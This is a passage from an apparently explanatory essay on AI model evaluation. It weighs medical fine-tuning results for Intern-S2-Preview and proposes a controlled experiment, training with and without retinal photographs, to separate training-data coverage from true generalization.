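| Type of brain tumour | 34.3% | 40.0% |
| Spread of melanoma | 72.9% | 76.8% |

Medical training clearly gave the starting model something it had lacked, and what it learned carried over to new hospitals. The brain tumour result is weak evidence, since the published percentages suggest a gain of four cases out of about 70. The training also added medical text, question-answering practice and reinforcement learning, so the gains do not show how much the images contributed. The researchers did not check which medical images Intern-S2-Preview had already been trained on.

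To separate coverage from generalization, researchers would have to train the same multimodal model twice, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with CLIP and drawings. One training set would include retinal photographs. The other would have none, not even as figures in papers, and would include other images instead to keep the sets the same size. Both would contain the same text about eye disease, so the models would differ only in the images they had seen. The researchers would then test both models on unpublished retinal photographs from several hospitals, and swap images between patients to confirm that the answers depended on the images.

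If the model trained without retinal photographs did about as well as the one trained with them, it would have generalized to an unseen domain. If it did much worse, the success of ordinary models on retinas would depend heavily on having such images in their training data. If both did badly, missing images could not be the main reason, and the researchers would have to check the image resolution, the captions or how they asked the question.

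Only a few companies could afford this experiment with a model the size of GPT-6 Astra, but a smaller open model would still be informative. A company could more cheaply publish how many medical images of each type its training data contain. Outside researchers could then compare those counts with accuracy, as Udandarao and colleagues did for CLIP, though this would again show only a correlation.
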